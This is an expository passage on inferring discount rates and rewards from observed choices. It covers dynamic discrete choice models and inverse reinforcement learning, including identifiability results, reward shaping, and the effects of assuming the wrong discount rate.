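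A second restriction can help choose between several solutions. In one example, the first equation has solutions γ = 0.17 and 0.90, and the second has solutions 0.07 and 0.90, so only 0.90 satisfies both. But sampling error can obscure the shared solution. When Abbring and Daljord add sampling error to this example, the solutions become 0.16 and 0.91 for one equation and 0.25 and 0.68 for the other. The closest pair is now 0.16 and 0.25, which suggests a low γ even though the true value is 0.90. They therefore recommend methods that estimate the whole set of possible values of γ.

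Plausible restrictions arise in many markets. For instance, a driver's reward points do not affect the immediate benefit of buying petrol, but they bring a future reward closer. If drivers buy more often as they approach the reward, this is evidence about γ. A known final period can also help, because choices in that period depend only on current payoffs. If payoffs stay the same over time, choices one period earlier then show how much weight the agent gives to the future.

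All of this requires an assumption about how the random terms are distributed. Abbring and Daljord report a result by Andriy Norets and Xun Tang showing that the choices are compatible with every discount rate if this distribution is almost unrestricted.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes an agent and tries to infer its reward. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition from Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* for a reward on states to make a given policy π optimal. For every state s and action a,

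(P_π(s) − P_a(s)) (I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0,

where P_π is the policy's transition matrix, P_π(s) is its row for s, and P_a(s) lists the probabilities of each next state after action a in s.

The discount rate enters only through the inverse matrix, which turns the reward into the policy's value. Changing γ therefore changes which rewards satisfy the inequalities. Take the earlier environment in which an agent at s goes to x and stays there, or goes to h, which leads to y, where it stays. Going to h is optimal when

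(1−γ)R(h) + γR(y) ≥ R(x).

An observer who assumes a low γ attributes the choice mainly to the reward at h, while one who assumes a high γ attributes it mainly to the reward at y.

A constant reward always satisfies the inequalities. To choose a more informative one, Ng and Russell maximise the total lead of the observed actions over the next-best ones, minus a penalty λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. With λ = 1/2 and rewards between −1 and 1, their method assigns 1 to h and −1 to x in this example at every assumed γ. It assigns 0 to y if the assumed γ is below 1/3, and 1 if it is above. Whether the agent appears to value y therefore depends on the assumed γ, which we cannot check from the agent's behaviour.

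A high γ also makes inference harder when the observer has to estimate the transition probabilities. Komanduru and Honorio prove that, given enough data, their method finds a reward that makes the observed policy optimal in the true environment. With ten states, raising γ from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the number of observations their guarantee requires by about 1,700, if the margin by which the policy can be optimal stays the same.

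### Observing an agent at two discount rates

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, ask whether more varied observations can determine the reward. Their agent receives a bonus for randomness equal to λ times the entropy of its choice. It behaves like the agent in the logit model, and the earlier formula gives its possible rewards, with λ ln π(a|s) in place of ln π(a|s). The values W(s) are again arbitrary, so for a given γ the observer still has one unknown per state.

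They then suppose that the observer sees two agents with the same reward but different discount rates or transition probabilities, all of which are known. If the two problems are "value-distinguishing", at most one reward fits both sets of choices, apart from an added constant. The condition is that the equations

w(s) − γ₁ Σ p₁(s′|s,a) w(s′) = z(s) − γ₂ Σ p₂(s′|s,a) z(s′), for all s and a,

have no solution in which the functions w and z both vary between states.

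When only the discount rates differ, a short derivation gives a simpler test. Let W₁ and W₂ be the two agents' values, and define

D = W₁ − W₂ and U = γ₁W₁ − γ₂W₂.

Subtracting the reward formula for one agent from that for the other gives

λ ln [π₁(a|s)/π₂(a|s)] = Σ p(s′|s,a) U(s′) − D(s).

Comparing actions in the same state eliminates D(s) and shows how the expected value of U depends on the action. The observer can therefore determine U, apart from a constant, if no function that varies between states has the same expected next value under every action in each state. D then follows from the equation, and

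W₁ = (U − γ₂D)/(γ₁ − γ₂).

The country passes this test. Its actions at High compare High with Medium, and its actions at Low compare Medium with Low, so a function with the same expected next value under every action must be constant. The environment with x, h and y fails because its only choice compares x with h and gives no separate information about y.

The two rates should also be far apart. Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated choices can cause large errors in the reward if the equations are nearly redundant. With rates of 0.90 and 0.95, the formula for W₁ divides by 0.05, which multiplies errors in U − γ₂D by 20.

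A second discount rate reveals the reward only if the observer already knows both rates. The choices depend on D and U, and for any two different rates g₁ and g₂ the equations

W₁′ − W₂′ = D and g₁W₁′ − g₂W₂′ = U

have a solution. The reward formula then gives a single reward that explains both agents' choices at these incorrect rates. So the observer can't use the two sets of choices to check the assumed rates.

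### Observing an agent in several environments

An observer can infer the discount rate itself by seeing how an agent's choices change between environments. Suppose that in each trial the agent chooses once between a small prize now and a large prize that arrives after zero, one or two steps, depending on the environment. It takes the large prize 73, 65 and 57 percent of the time, so the log odds are 1, 0.6 and 0.28. The first step of delay lowers the log odds by 0.4 and the second by 0.32. The second step has the same consequences as the first, but each comes one step later, so γ is the ratio 0.32/0.4 = 0.8. The observer doesn't need to know the value of either prize, or of any reward or penalty for waiting that is the same at each step, but the rewards must not change between environments.

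Observing an agent in several environments can also narrow down the reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that an observer who can choose the environments can find a reward on d states to within ε using a number of environments that grows only in proportion to log(d/ε). Cao and colleagues note that, for agents without the entropy bonus, such results determine the reward only up to scale and an added constant.

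*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that the economic and machine learning approaches use the same model. It also estimates quantities that depend on the reward, such as the expected return of a policy the agent did not follow. To do this, it fixes the reward with a normalisation, for example by setting the reward of a reference action. As in the bus example, this does not determine γ, so estimating the reward and the discount rate together requires a further restriction or more varied observations. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that a reward learned from sufficiently different environments can be useful in new ones, even when it is not fully identified.

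### Assuming the wrong discount rate

Programs that infer rewards generally need a value for γ. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) prove that a program that uses the wrong γ is not guaranteed to find a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one, even with unlimited data. The only exception is an environment in which actions never affect the transition probabilities. These results are for rewards R(s,a,s′) that can depend on the state, the action and the next state.

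The theorem covers any model of behaviour in which potential shaping at the agent's own discount rate leaves its choices unchanged. This includes optimal behaviour and the standard models of partly random behaviour. Shaping at rate γ₁ adds γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step. If the potential Φ is X at one state and 0 elsewhere, the agent gains γ₁X on entering that state and loses X one step later. Discounted at γ₁, the two amounts cancel. At another rate γ₂, each entry changes the agent's value by (γ₁ − γ₂)X, discounted to the time of entry. If X is large enough, this change outweighs the original reward.

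For example, suppose an agent can stay in either of two states, x and y, or move between them, and its reward is 0 everywhere. Shaping at γ₁ = 0.9 with Φ(y) = 10 gives 9 for moving to y, −10 for leaving it, −1 for staying there and 0 for staying at x. The optimal policies for the shaped reward are:

| Discount rate | Optimal policies |
| --- | --- |
| below 0.9 | go to y and stay |
| 0.9 | all |
| above 0.9 | go to x and stay |

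An observer cannot distinguish the shaped reward from the zero reward by watching an agent with γ = 0.9. At every other discount rate, the two rewards have different optimal policies.

In this environment, no reward that depends only on the state has a change point, because each state leads to both states in one step. If the observer knows that reward has this form, assuming the wrong γ is harmless, because the true and assumed rates give the same optimal policies for every possible reward. This is consistent with the theorem, whose shaped reward depends on the move as well as the state. Skalse and Abate note that their negative results may not hold if the possible rewards are limited.

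Limiting rewards to states does not always help. In the environment with x, h and y, suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 goes to h because the rewards are 0 at h, 1 at x and 2 at y. An observer who assumes γ = 0.1 could infer rewards of 2 at h, 1 at x and 0 at y, which also make h optimal at that rate. But at the agent's true rate, the inferred rewards would make x the better choice. In general, if an observer knows all the optimal policies and considers every reward on states, assuming the wrong rate is safe exactly when every such reward has the same optimal policies at both rates.

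Skalse and Abate explain that, for example, γ does not affect which policies are optimal when only one transition has a nonzero reward. This is true if the reward is positive and the environment is deterministic, but not in every stochastic environment. In the earlier choice between a gamble and a longer but certain route, the optimal choice changes at γ = 1/2, even if staying at the goal is the only rewarded transition.

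The theorem requires exactly the same optimal policies, so it does not show how much harm a small error in γ does. Skalse and Abate expect similar rates to give similar results, but leave the question open. They find it surprising that γ must be exact, since researchers often choose it somewhat arbitrarily and may be unable to determine afterwards which rate an agent used.

People often reverse their choices as the outcomes get closer, so they may not have a single discount rate. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) points out that earlier work on how far behaviour can identify rewards, including work by Ng and Russell and by Cao and colleagues, assumes a constant rate. Some programs for inferring rewards allow for hyperbolic discounting, in which the rate varies with the delay, but the papers that introduced them did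 not establish how far they can determine the reward.
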